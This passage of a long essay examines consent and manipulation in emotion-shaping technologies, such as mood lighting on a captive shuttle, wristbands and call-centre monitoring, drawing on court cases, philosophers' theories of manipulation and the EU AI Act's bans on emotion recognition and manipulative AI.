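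James's wife makes the same threat in both versions. Kiener concludes that James consents voluntarily only in the first, because only control by the people who receive the consent counts. In a later book, Kiener (2023) develops this into a general theory, in which consent is voluntary if the way someone obtained it meets certain principles of justification between the two parties.

Kiener reaches the conclusion about James by assuming that surgeons may operate on donors only with voluntary consent. Someone could reply that the operation is permissible because it is James's best remaining option, even though his consent is not fully voluntary. Under both views, the surgeon who could have helped and did not deserves condemnation.

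The employer is more like that surgeon than like one treating appendicitis. A surgeon who removes an appendix did not cause the illness and has no gentler way to cure it. An employer often decides whether riders get a plain-lit seat, a later start when the bus is late, or a second bus. If it leaves them to choose between soothing lights and a miserable delay it could have prevented, it has arranged the choice in its own favour.

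Wall thinks that interference by other people, as opposed to natural obstacles, matters less to the value of someone's options than philosophers usually suppose. Wall may be right about the value of options, but consent is permission given to a particular party, so that party's conduct seems relevant to whether the consent counts. Surgery also benefits the patient, so an employer cannot rely on the comparison with surgery if the lights mainly save it from complaints.

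### A detained patient and brain surgery

In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court had to decide whether a man in state custody could consent to brain surgery meant to change his emotions. According to Law Quadrangle, it was the first court case on the propriety of psychosurgery.

The patient, whom the judges called John Doe, had been in a state hospital since 1955, when a court committed him without a criminal trial after he was charged with murder and rape. Two doctors wanted to compare brain surgery with a hormone-suppressing drug as ways of controlling aggression in 24 detained men. Doe was the only suitable candidate they could find for the surgery. He signed a consent form, and two committees approved the plan. The doctors were about to place electrodes in his brain when a campaigner named Kaimowitz alerted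 a newspaper and went to court.

The judges found that Doe's consent failed on capacity, information and voluntariness:

- Doe was intelligent enough to understand the plan, but for 17 years the hospital had made nearly every important decision for him. He testified how extraordinary it was for a doctor to ask what he wanted.
- Nobody knew enough about the effects of the operation to inform him properly.
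- His release might depend on pleasing the staff. They also controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. The judges called this atmosphere "inherently coercive", even if nobody pressed him directly.

While still detained, Doe said that he would want the operation even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. After the court ordered his release, he withdrew his consent. This suggests that detention had influenced his consent, though he may also have learned more about the risks during the trial.

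The judges ruled that involuntarily detained patients could not consent to experimental psychosurgery. They also relied on the First Amendment, reasoning that the freedom to express ideas is meaningless without the freedom to generate them. Psychosurgery often blunted emotions and limited people's ability to form new ideas, and one surgeon had promoted it as "sedative neurosurgery" that made patients quiet and manageable. This reasoning protects the mind even when no one has tried to convey a message to it, which the captive-audience cases seldom do.

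On its own, the argument about coercion would mean that detained patients could not consent to anything, even the removal of a tumour. The judges avoided that result by setting a higher standard for consent when a procedure is experimental, dangerous and intrusive. They said explicitly that detained patients could consent to accepted brain surgery. Consent to dimming a lamp would therefore have to meet a much lower standard than consent to an operation. The ruling came from a trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

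### The power to change one's mind

Staff at the Iowa Security Medical Facility, which held prisoners and mental patients, injected inmates with apomorphine for swearing, lying or not getting up. The drug made them vomit for 15 minutes to an hour. Nurses gave the injections without a doctor's specific authorisation, sometimes based on another inmate's report. Some inmates had signed a consent form, but staff did not let them withdraw their consent.

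The Eighth Circuit's *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973) held that this was cruel and unusual punishment unless the inmate had knowingly and intelligently consented, and that calling it treatment made no difference. The judges allowed the drug but required a written consent form that explained the purpose, risks and effects, and a doctor's certificate that the inmate understood it. A doctor had to authorise each injection, based on what professional staff had personally seen. Inmates could revoke their consent at any time by telling any member of staff, who had to immediately give them a form to sign.

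A similar safeguard in a California statute let patients refuse psychosurgery and withdraw written consent at any time, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Aden v. Younger*.

One court accepted consent from inmates in Iowa and the other did not accept it from Doe, although the inmates depended on staff about as heavily as he did. The difference makes more sense if being able to withdraw can partly make up for doubts about how freely someone agreed. An inmate who has had one injection can refuse the next, but withdrawing consent after surgery cannot restore destroyed brain tissue.

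Light and music are even easier to stop, and the Iowa conditions would suit them fairly well. A rider could withdraw her consent by telling the driver, without putting it in writing. But the inmates knew when they were being treated, whereas a rider who has not noticed the light would not think to withdraw, so the operator would have to remind people that the system is running. Regular reminders matter even more in a care home, because a consent form signed on admission day does not ensure that residents keep making their own decisions, which Wall distinguishes from living a life they once chose.

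### Rules for research on prisoners

In 1978 the US government adopted special rules for prisoner research that its health department conducts or funds. The rules restrict what researchers may ask of prisoners and how they may ask it, but they don't assume that prisoners can't consent.

Permitted studies mainly concern imprisonment itself, conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and practices likely to improve the participants' health or well-being. An ethics board must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners so in advance. The benefits of taking part must not be so attractive, compared with ordinary life in the prison, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. This rule addresses the problem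 of Doe's lamp, since a small comfort can strongly tempt someone who has very few.

The board must also find that volunteers outside prison would accept the risks. An operator could apply this test by trying its system on people who can easily leave. If passengers with a choice of buses avoid the one with adaptive lighting, the consent of riders without a choice deserves little weight. Their willingness to ride it would be weaker evidence in its favor, since riding such a bus occasionally is different from riding it every day.

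These rules apply to research, and an employer who routinely adjusts the lights is not doing research. A university team would therefore face much closer scrutiny for studying the shuttle for two weeks than the employer would for running it for ten years.

### Asking employees

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that people give consent freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on Consent*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. It concludes that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they handle about staff.

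The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences. In its example, an employer asks the people who sit in part of an office whether they agree to appear in a film that will be shot there. Those who say no get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends. The shuttle's employer could meet this standard only if a rider who refused could get to work another way, about as quickly and comfortably.

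In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority reasoned similarly about a school in Skellefteå that had used facial recognition to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held that pupils depend too heavily on their school for the consent to be valid, and fined the municipality 200,000 kronor.

*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023) reports on focus groups about devices and software that monitor well-being at work. It concludes that workplace power relations limit people's ability to withhold consent and can make their consent "meaningless". Participants wanted changes to the technology, to how employers use it, and to the policies around it, which suggests that a better consent form alone would not satisfy them.

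Rejecting consent as a legal basis does not automatically protect workers, because the GDPR also lets organisations use personal data on other grounds, including their own legitimate interests when these outweigh the person's. An employer that accepts that its staff cannot freely agree may conclude that it does not need to ask them.

Legal protection also depends on the type of sensor. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga explain in *EU law and emotion data* (2023) that the GDPR gives special protection to heart rate and similar bodily data as health data, but does not give it to emotions inferred from a face or voice. A wristband would therefore require one of a short list of special justifications, such as explicit consent, while a camera that drew the same conclusion about a rider's mood might not. Lights that dim on a timer use no personal data, so the GDPR would not require the employer to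 ask anyone.

### When one person's yes changes everyone's surroundings

Surgery affects mainly the patient who agrees to it, but a rider who agrees to blue light also agrees to it for the person in the next seat. Requiring everyone's consent would usually mean leaving the system off. Suppose each rider has a 97% chance of agreeing, roughly the share who did not firmly oppose the radio on Washington's streetcars. If the riders decide independently, the chance that all 50 people on a bus agree is

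0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Even a very popular system would face at least one objector on almost four trips out of five.

A majority vote can settle what happens in a shared cabin, but the riders who lose the vote have not consented. Voting is fairest when different people lose each time, but a regular rider who cannot bear the music will lose every morning. The employer could instead leave half the bus in ordinary light, as railways set aside quiet carriages, though a rider who always sat there would show colleagues and managers that she had refused.

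It is a little easier to exempt individual riders from measurement than from lighting. Software could ignore the faces of riders who had refused, but if it identifies those riders by camera, it would have to scan their faces first.

### Unions, parents and proxies

A union can refuse on behalf of its members without exposing any one of them to the employer's displeasure. It can also hire experts, bargain over which emotional state the system should aim for and, where the law allows, call a strike. In Germany, elected works councils have a legal right to share in decisions about equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

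Agreement from a strong union is therefore good evidence that the terms are fair. But unions also make trades, and members might accept emotion monitoring in return for higher pay, leaving a minority to put up with something it hates. A union can reasonably settle the lighting in a shared canteen, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether one member's heart rate goes to her manager. It also does not represent customers whose voices the same software analyses.

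Parents make many decisions for their children, but their authority depends on acting in the child's interests. US rules on research with children generally require a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it. This model is sensible for a headband but harder to apply to a classroom system, because a parent who says yes also changes the lesson for everyone else's children. Parents may also feel pressure to agree if they think refusing will mark their child as difficult.

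For a resident with dementia, a relative or other legal representative may have to decide. They can ask what she would have wanted or what would be best for her now. The answers may differ if she always preferred silence but now seems to enjoy the music. The judges in *Kaimowitz* set an outer limit on a representative's power when they held that a parent or guardian could not authorise experimental psychosurgery that the patient had no legal power to accept. A representative's signature can also mislead. Doe's parents had signed, but they testified that they had agreed only to the electrodes, not the surgery.

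A proxy's consent should at most allow staff to begin. After that, staff can ask the resident each time, as Moyle's team did with the robot seal. A resident who covers the lamp, or tries to leave whenever the music starts, has withdrawn consent as clearly as she can. A daughter who accepts the five o'clock programme for her mother has no authority to accept it for the other 29 people in the lounge.

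### How much consent can justify

Consent alone can justify an influence when the influence affects only the person who agreed to it, and that person understands it and can refuse or stop it without losing anything that matters. A worker who chooses a calming soundtrack for her own headphones meets these conditions if her employer neither records the choice nor cares about it. So does a bus rider who turns on the speaker in his own headrest, even though he cannot get off.

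When the influence affects everyone in a shared room, lasts for years, or comes from someone with power over the person, consent is one of several safeguards. A refusal should still count, because people rarely risk annoying an employer or a carer without a reason. Agreement is weaker evidence and needs support from something else, such as a union that could have refused, a reviewer with no stake in the result, or proof that people with other options accept the same terms.

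Consent cannot justify emotional influence if people do not know about it, cannot understand it, or expect to lose their job or their place in a care home by refusing. The operator then needs another justification, and sometimes has one. A resident who is terrified every evening needs comfort whether or not she is able to agree to it, and her carers must judge what they do by whether it helps her. An employer who wants fewer complaints about a late bus has no such justification.

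## Telling acceptable adaptation from manipulation

A carer who calms a terrified resident and an employer who calms riders on a late bus might use the same amber lamp, and both may lack valid consent. If one of them acts well and the other does not, something other than the lamp or consent must explain the difference. Theories of manipulation are attempts to identify what that is.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which closes off people's options, and from rational persuasion, which gives them reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses whether everything in between counts as manipulation. Nearly everything an emotion-shaping system does falls in between. Dimming a light, for example, neither closes off an option nor gives a reason. The same is true of singing a lullaby to a baby, which few people would call manipulation.

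### Influence that people do not notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it if they tried. People who find out later feel "played".

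One of their examples is a 2017 Australian newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that allegedly described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A company that targeted advertisements this way would know when each teenager was easiest to sway, and the teenager would not see that their emotions had been used to target them.

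Susser and colleagues argue that secrecy matters because people can allow for an influence they know about. This fits Russell's claim that a good mood affects judgment only while people do not trace it to its real source. The definition also concerns decisions, so amber light that makes a journey more pleasant without changing anything the rider decides is not manipulation in this sense. It could become manipulation if the employer used it to affect whether she complains.

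Suppose the employer puts up an honest sign: "We dim the lights during delays so that fewer people complain." The employer is hiding nothing, so by this definition is not manipulating anyone. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, but this employer has not tried to hide anything. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, points out that people may know that someone is playing on their emotions, and the tactic may still succeed. The needy goodbyes from companion apps, for example, were in plain sight and still kept people talking.

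Openness probably protects people less when they cannot leave. A rider who cannot get off can read the sign and discount her improved opinion of the employer, but she cannot easily choose to stay alert under soothing light.

Hidden influence can also help the people it affects. Some cafeterias put healthy food at eye level so that people choose more of it without thinking. Susser and colleagues call this "plausibly manipulative" but allow that its benefits might justify it, so they treat manipulation as a harm to weigh against benefits, not as grounds for an automatic ban. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that empirical tests are needed to show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy at all. The shuttle's employer could begin such a test by comparing how many riders complain after similar delays with the lights on and off.

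### Feelings that fit the facts

Noggle judges an influence more by where it pushes people than by whether it is hidden. He describes belief, desire and emotion as "levers", each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what is important. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move one of another person's levers away from what the manipulator thinks is its ideal setting.

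In one of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. It would be fitting for Peter to feel regret, but Paul wants him to dislike Mary, so he tries to make Peter angry. In another, Jill is worried about losing her job, and Jack brings this up while they are deciding whose family to visit, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Jill's worry may be justified, but it has nothing to do with the visit.

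The same methods are harmless when they move someone's emotions closer to what the facts warrant. A campaigner is not manipulating a listener by describing starving children vividly to make the listener as sad as the facts warrant. This standard makes it easier to defend influence that is hidden but benign. For example, staff who quietly soften the light for a resident frightened by a shadow are bringing her fear closer to what her situation warrants.

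Noggle judges whether an emotion fits the situation by the influencer's own opinion, partly by analogy with lying, since a person who sincerely says something false has not lied. The drawback is that a sincere operator never manipulates. An employer who honestly thinks riders have no right to be angry could soothe them every morning without manipulating them, even if its own timetable caused the delays. Noggle accepts results like this and adds that we can criticise sincere people on other grounds. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate, but may behave worse than someone who only pretends to be racist.

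Intentions are also hard to prove. If Smith makes Jones furious, an observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle doubts that blame or punishment can work well when so much is hidden in someone's mind. Operators of emotion-shaping systems may leave better evidence, because the software's records could contain its estimate of the riders' anger, the target state and the predicted effect of the lights, though not how angry the employer thought the riders had a right to be.

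### Indifference to reasons

Many operators will have set the target emotion to "calm" and left it there without asking whether calm suits the circumstances. Klenk's theory in *Interpersonal Manipulation* fits these operators better. It holds that manipulators choose a method of influence without regard to whether it will reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk used to call this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* changes the term to "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

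Klenk's counterexample to Noggle is a politician who makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents, because their anger will put off undecided voters. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so the politician has not pushed anyone away from a fitting emotion, but he still seems to be manipulating his opponents.

On this view, manipulation can be unintentional, so software that learns its own methods can manipulate people even if nobody meant it to. A system rewarded for bringing a rider's estimated feeling closer to the target gets the same reward whether or not the rider has learned anything about the delay. It may therefore learn methods that don't depend on giving the rider a reason to feel differently.

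Disclosure doesn't necessarily help either. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that indifference explains how revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can itself be manipulative. For example, an employer might word the sign about its "caring cabin" purely to make riders feel looked after.

But much harmless comfort is also indifferent to reasons. A nurse who chats about holidays while giving an injection chooses the topic to distract the patient, and it reveals no reason to be less afraid. A defender of the theory could call this manipulation and deny that all manipulation is wrong. The label would then apply to nearly every use of mood lighting, good or bad, and telling the good uses from the bad would require another test.

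The table applies the three definitions to some simple cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not the philosophers' own.

| Case | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff announce an arrival time because riders need it | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The employer secretly dims the lights to prevent complaints it thinks are fair | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
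| The employer does the same, with an honest sign | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The employer secretly dims the lights to prevent complaints it sincerely thinks are unreasonable | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| A nurse distracts a patient who is too frightened of an injection | Not manipulation if it changes no decision | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

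### A heartbeat that was not their own

EmotionCheck, a wristband from Cornell University, calms people by tapping the wrist like a slow pulse. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which 67 students had to give a presentation. Some got no vibration, some felt their real heartbeat, some felt 60 beats a minute and were told it was their own heartbeat, and some felt the same 60 beats with no explanation.

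Students who believed the slow beat was their own heartbeat reported less anxiety than those with no vibration (p = 0.014) and those who felt their real heartbeat (p = 0.018). Vibration without an explanation did not keep anxiety low. The groups were small and the researchers measured anxiety only by questionnaire, but the comparison suggests that the students' false belief accounted for much of the effect.

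The band's inventor told a student newspaper, The Cornell Daily Sun, something similar. In *Cornell researchers create mental health personal aid* (2018), he says wearers have the impression of feeling their own pulse when "you're not really thinking about it". He says they can concentrate on a task while the band acts "in the back of their mind".

A team that included Tsakiris tested doppel, another vibrating wristband, on people waiting to give a speech. The team told all of them that the device was measuring their blood pressure. Those who felt a slow, heartbeat-like vibration reported less anxiety and showed a smaller rise in skin conductance, a measure of arousal, than those whose device was off. Nobody had told them that the beat was their own, so the effect does not seem to require that belief. But the story about blood pressure was also false, and it hid the device's purpose. Neither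 experiment included a group that was fully informed.

Sun and colleagues also found disagreement among older studies. In one, a changing tone that researchers described as neutral affected people's ratings of pictures only when they were told to ignore it, which suggests the effect came from inattention rather than a mistaken belief. In another, 54 students who feared enclosed spaces spent half an hour in a small chamber. Those who heard signals of their real heart rate were less afraid afterwards than those who heard a steady tone or nothing, so honest feedback can sometimes help. The reviewers rated only four of the 25 studies as good.

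Even if some calming effects depend on ignorance, a person who buys an EmotionCheck band can use it honestly by choosing it with full knowledge and then forgetting about it during a speech, much as people set a watch five minutes fast. An employer who hands out the bands under a cover story makes that choice for the staff, and has a lasting reason to keep them ignorant because explaining the band might stop it from working. Sun and colleagues advise designers to present the signal as the wearer's own, and warn that exaggerated signals may lead people to notice the manipulation. A researcher can correct a false story when the session ends, but when staff wear the band on every shift, there is no set point at which the employer would correct it.

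### What captivity adds

Noggle sets aside cases in which someone limits a person's options instead of influencing their mind. He compares limiting options to herding cattle, and influencing the mind to riding a horse. The shuttle's employer does both, since the closed doors limit what a rider can do and the lights change how she feels about it.

Shaping people's emotions and keeping them from leaving are worse together than either is alone. An angry customer who is soothed by a shop can still walk out. A rider who cannot leave can only complain, which Hirschman calls "voice", and an employer that soothes her anger at real mistreatment weakens her motive to complain.

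The employer could reply that anger would do her no good. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, examines a political version of this argument. When James Baldwin debated William F. Buckley in 1965, Buckley did not dispute much of what Baldwin said about American racism, but warned that black anger would only hurt black people. Srinivasan answers that anger can be apt even when it is counterproductive. Anger is apt if someone has done wrong, the angry person knows this and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportionate to the wrong. An unfaithful lover who says "don't be angry, it will only make me cheat more" has changed the subject from whether the anger is justified to whether it is useful.

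She thinks apt anger is valuable because it is a way of appreciating an injustice and not merely knowing about it. It also calls on other people to recognise the wrong. She suspects that advice to calm down is often an attempt at "social control".

Srinivasan is writing about oppression, so applying the argument to buses and care homes is an inference. A late bus is a much smaller wrong, and may be no wrong at all if snow caused the delay. But an employer that docks people's pay when its own shuttle makes them late has mistreated them, and their anger expresses a claim that it owes them an answer. A closed-loop system treats that anger as a number to reduce. The rider may feel better and still have been wronged, because nobody answered her.

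Hildebrand and Jackson argue that victims face a dilemma: they can be angry, or they can give up their anger to correct the injustice. A system that soothes victims takes this choice away from them and removes their anger without correcting the injustice.

### When anger does harm

Some anger mainly hurts the person who feels it, or puts others in danger. Paytas (2022) argues in *Aptness Isn't Enough* that people should try to get rid of their anger even when it is apt. Anger makes people rely on stereotypes, see malice in ambiguous behaviour and make decisions too quickly. It also includes hostility and a wish to retaliate, which are arguably bad in themselves. People can recognise a wrong, condemn it and fight it without any of this, as Gandhi and Mandela largely did.

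Srinivasan concedes that there may be moral reasons against apt anger when it would harm others, and denies only that bad consequences settle the matter automatically. Where the harm is serious and close, both of them could accept calming someone down.

But the argument justifies less intervention by operators than it may seem to. Paytas recommends that people make their own characters less prone to anger, which does not justify sedating others. He also wants people to keep objecting to wrongdoing, so an operator who followed his advice would have to remove riders' hostility without suppressing their objections. A system that tracks valence and arousal cannot separate the two. It would classify both a rider writing a firm letter to the transport manager and a rider about to hit someone as displeased and stirred up.

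### Five working questions

No single theory sorts the cases well, but together they suggest what to ask about any emotion-shaping system:

- Whose end is served? Comfort for the rider and fewer complaints for the employer can coincide, so it helps to ask what the operator would do if they came apart.
- Would the effect survive disclosure? If people would stop responding once they knew the purpose, the influence probably depends on their ignorance. If they would respond but object, openness has not solved the problem.
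- Does the feeling fit the facts? Fear of a shadow and fear of a violent colleague call for different responses, even if they produce the same heart rate.
- Can the person refuse without penalty? A switch that a manager can see someone use does not meet this test.
- Is the cause left untouched? Soothing is easier to defend when the operator is also fixing the problem, or when nobody can fix it.

Disclosure is often poor even among designers who publish their work. Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, reviewed 134 interactive systems, many of them meant to affect people's emotions, attention or behaviour. The papers describing 56 of these systems did not discuss the inner states that the systems collected. Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, so the proportion may differ among other systems.

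Fit is the hardest to judge. Under Inoshita's rule, people have the final say about what their feelings mean, but they can still be wrong about the facts. A rider may know that she is angry with her employer but be mistaken that her employer caused the delay. She can explain her reasons and hear a reply, whereas software that reads her face cannot detect what she is angry about or whether it happened.

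### An enraged driver

A driver is tailgating a car at 100 km/h after it cut in front of him. His anger may be warranted, but other people could die, and their safety is a good enough reason to try to calm him. It does not justify every available method. In simulators, a voice offering charitable explanations for bad traffic has worked better than coloured light.

The voice also does well under all three theories, provided it doesn't invent facts. The driver can hear it, and "they may not have seen you" gives him a reason to reconsider. Noggle's standard is that emotions should make the most relevant things stand out, and at that speed the most relevant thing is the road. An intervention can therefore redirect the driver's attention to the road without denying that he has a grievance.

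Safety justifies soothing the driver only while his anger is dangerous. If he is angry because his delivery company's schedule forces him to speed, soothing him leaves the schedule unchanged. The company would have no safety reason to keep soothing him in the depot, where he might ask for a better schedule.

### Riders on a delayed shuttle

Telling riders the honest arrival time passes every test, because they want to know it and knowing it is what helps them. The lights, by contrast, mainly spare the employer complaints. Riders cannot escape the lights, which do not make the bus arrive any sooner.

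How bad this is depends on why the bus is late. If snow has closed the road, anger at the employer is misplaced, and soft light may be a small kindness. If the employer has cut the number of drivers, the anger is justified, and using the lights to calm it is manipulation according to both Susser and colleagues and Klenk. For Noggle, it depends on what the employer believed. An employer that had never considered whether the anger was justified would not count as manipulative, which seems a poor reason to excuse it. An honest sign about the lights would meet Susser and colleagues' objection, but riders would still have a late bus and no way to refuse the light.

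### A grieving call-centre worker

A woman returns to work two weeks after her father's death. The software detects that her voice is flat and shows a heart icon as a prompt to sound warmer, and her score falls if she does not.

Her sadness fits the facts, and the icon serves the company. But this may not be manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. She knows what the icon is meant to make her do and what will happen if she ignores it, so it resembles coercion more than trickery. Klenk counts some kinds of pressure as manipulation, such as a husband's threat to hurt himself unless his wife eats his cooking. The theories differ on what to call the company's conduct, but a system can be unacceptable without being manipulative, and this one penalises her for grieving.

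Srinivasan extends her account from anger to sadness and despair. She is concerned with responses to injustice. A natural death is usually not an injustice, but losing a bonus because of it arguably is. In that case, the worker faces something like the choice Srinivasan describes, between feeling what fits the situation and protecting their position.

Nobody can remove the cause of the worker's grief, so comfort is not objectionable just because it leaves the cause in place. But her employer can still remove what makes her shifts harder, by giving her leave or sending calls about bereavement to someone else. Quiet music in her headset is for her benefit if she asks for it and nobody scores her for it.

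### A frightened resident with dementia

Relief serves the resident's own ends when she is terrified every evening because she cannot find her mother. If a carer sits with her, or offers her a robot seal that she can push away, the comfort probably doesn't depend on hiding anything from her. The lamp is harder for her to refuse, so staff would have to watch for signs that it distresses her.

By Klenk's definition the lamp is still manipulation, because staff chose it for its effect, not to reveal a reason. The label matters little here, since she may be unable to use a reason tonight. Telling her that her mother is on the way is harder to justify under all three theories. It is deception, which Susser and colleagues and Noggle both treat as a form of manipulation, and a carer who says it would have to argue that nothing more honest relieves her terror.

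Staff also have to find out whether the fear is mistaken. Fakhoury argues in *Oppositional Anger* that anger at injustice can be apt even if the person's own reason for it does not match the wrong that justifies it. She is writing about systemic injustice, but the idea seems to apply to people who can no longer describe what happened to them. A resident who screams that a carer stole her purse may be wrong about the theft but right to fear the carer, if the carer handled her roughly that morning. The lamp would calm her whether or not her fear was justified. If it was, she would stop protesting but remain in the same carer's care.

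## What statutes and regulators forbid

The law in Europe and California restricts sensing emotions far more tightly than changing them, because lawmakers have mostly written rules about things inspectors can check. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a camera estimates emotions than to find out whether a resident's fear is justified or why an employer wants its riders calm.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires a notice for some others and does not restrict the rest. It applies to both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, so an employer cannot leave compliance to its software supplier.

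The AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets them, with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. To find out whether the ban covers a system, an operator can ask four questions:

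1. Is it an AI system? Lights on a simple timer are not.
2. Does it infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice?
3. Does it do so at work or in education?
4. Is its purpose something other than medical care or safety?

The ban applies only if all four answers are yes.

The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude". The ban does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, which the Act treats as physical states. It also does not cover software that only records expressions. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its presenters smile at the camera, as long as the software does not infer that they are happy. By the same reasoning, Burger King could probably count how often its workers say "please" and "thank you" in Europe, so this part of the law does little about emotional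 labour.

### Why text escapes

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads it as covering only systems that use such data. It takes this condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, to keep the rules consistent. The Commission's list of biometric sources includes gait, posture, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what a person types.

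An employer therefore may not infer anger from the way an employee types a message, but the ban does not stop it from inferring anger from the message's words. This distinction is strange because employees' messages can reveal at least as much about their feelings as their typing does, and tools that scan workplace chat for "sentiment" are already on the market.

A dispute over the definition of biometric data could narrow the ban further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's own definition omits that requirement, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) says the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. The Commission uses the broader definition. If the Court of Justice chose the narrower one, the ban might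 not cover a camera that can read a worker's mood but cannot identify the worker.

### What counts as work or education

"Workplace" covers offices, warehouses, shops, cars and temporary sites, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. "Education" covers public and private institutions for every age group, including online courses. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that recognises emotions. People may use it on their own, but a school may not require its pupils to use it.

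Under the ban, a European school could not use the Jinhua headbands or the Hangzhou cameras described earlier, because the Commission lists inferring pupils' interest or attention as an example of a forbidden use. It probably could not require pupils to use the version of AutoTutor that read their faces and posture, even though that version helped some struggling students. The glasses that showed teachers which pupils were stuck should be lawful, because they relied on pupils' work in the maths software and not on data from their bodies.

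The European Commission says that a call centre may not track its agents' emotions through webcams or voice recognition, but that the ban does not stop it from tracking customers' anger or impatience. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an agent's personal training if the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect the agent's assessment or promotion. A heart icon that only the agent sees might meet those conditions, but a supervisor's dashboard would not.

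It is less clear how the ban applies to the shuttle. The driver is at work, so the employer may not read the driver's emotions without a medical or safety reason. The riders are only on their way to work, and the Commission describes a workplace as somewhere people carry out tasks their employer or organisation has assigned. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the relevant recital extends to situations "related to" the workplace, and an employer's own bus seems closely related to it. A court would probably apply the ban to the riders, but the employer would have an argument against it. The ban would not apply to ordinary passengers on a city bus.

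Cameras aimed at customers or patients also capture the staff who serve them. The Commission accepts this if staff are not the system's main target, and tells operators to use safeguards and make sure the system does not harm employees. This approach is practical for a football stadium but less reassuring for a nurse who is on camera every shift.

### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission limits therapeutic uses of mood monitoring at work to certified medical devices. It says that general monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify, though companies that sell it to employers often present it as a benefit to staff. A system for detecting burnout or depression at work is also illegal, but software that helps an employee with autism to understand colleagues' emotions is allowed.

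Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may not measure its staff's anxiety or boredom in general, but it may monitor their stress or concentration during work where a lapse would be dangerous, such as work with heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals. It must first consider less intrusive methods, limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary, and not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

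A factory supervisor told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. That use would not need the exception, because fatigue is not an emotion under the Act. The drowsiness warnings that European law requires in cars do not need it either. In practice the distinction may be hard to maintain, because a tired worker can look much like a dejected one. The Future of Privacy Forum criticises the "thin line" between fatigue and emotion.

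EU countries may protect workers more strictly. For example, a national law could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act protects everyone in the EU, including passengers and care-home residents. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

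Some of the European Commission's examples resemble the shuttle, including background audio or images that alter people's moods, and imperceptible physical sensations that influence their emotions. The manipulation need not be intentional, because the ban also covers software that learns manipulative techniques in training. The ban can also apply when people know about an influence but cannot resist it, so an honest sign in the cabin would not be a complete defence. On both points the Act is closer to Klenk's theory of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues' theory, which requires the influence to be intentional and hidden.

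The Act still does not prohibit most mood control, because a banned technique must affect behaviour as well as feeling. It must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done. Making a bus rider calmer does not meet that condition by itself, but it arguably does if the rider would otherwise have complained about the bus being late.

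Her case would then fail because the harm is not significant. To judge whether harm is significant, the European Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. It treats short-lived, reversible effects as less serious unless they happen often. The rider's daily commute would help her case because the effects would be frequent, but an unwritten complaint is much less serious than the Commission's examples, which include suicide, eating disorders and the loss of savings.

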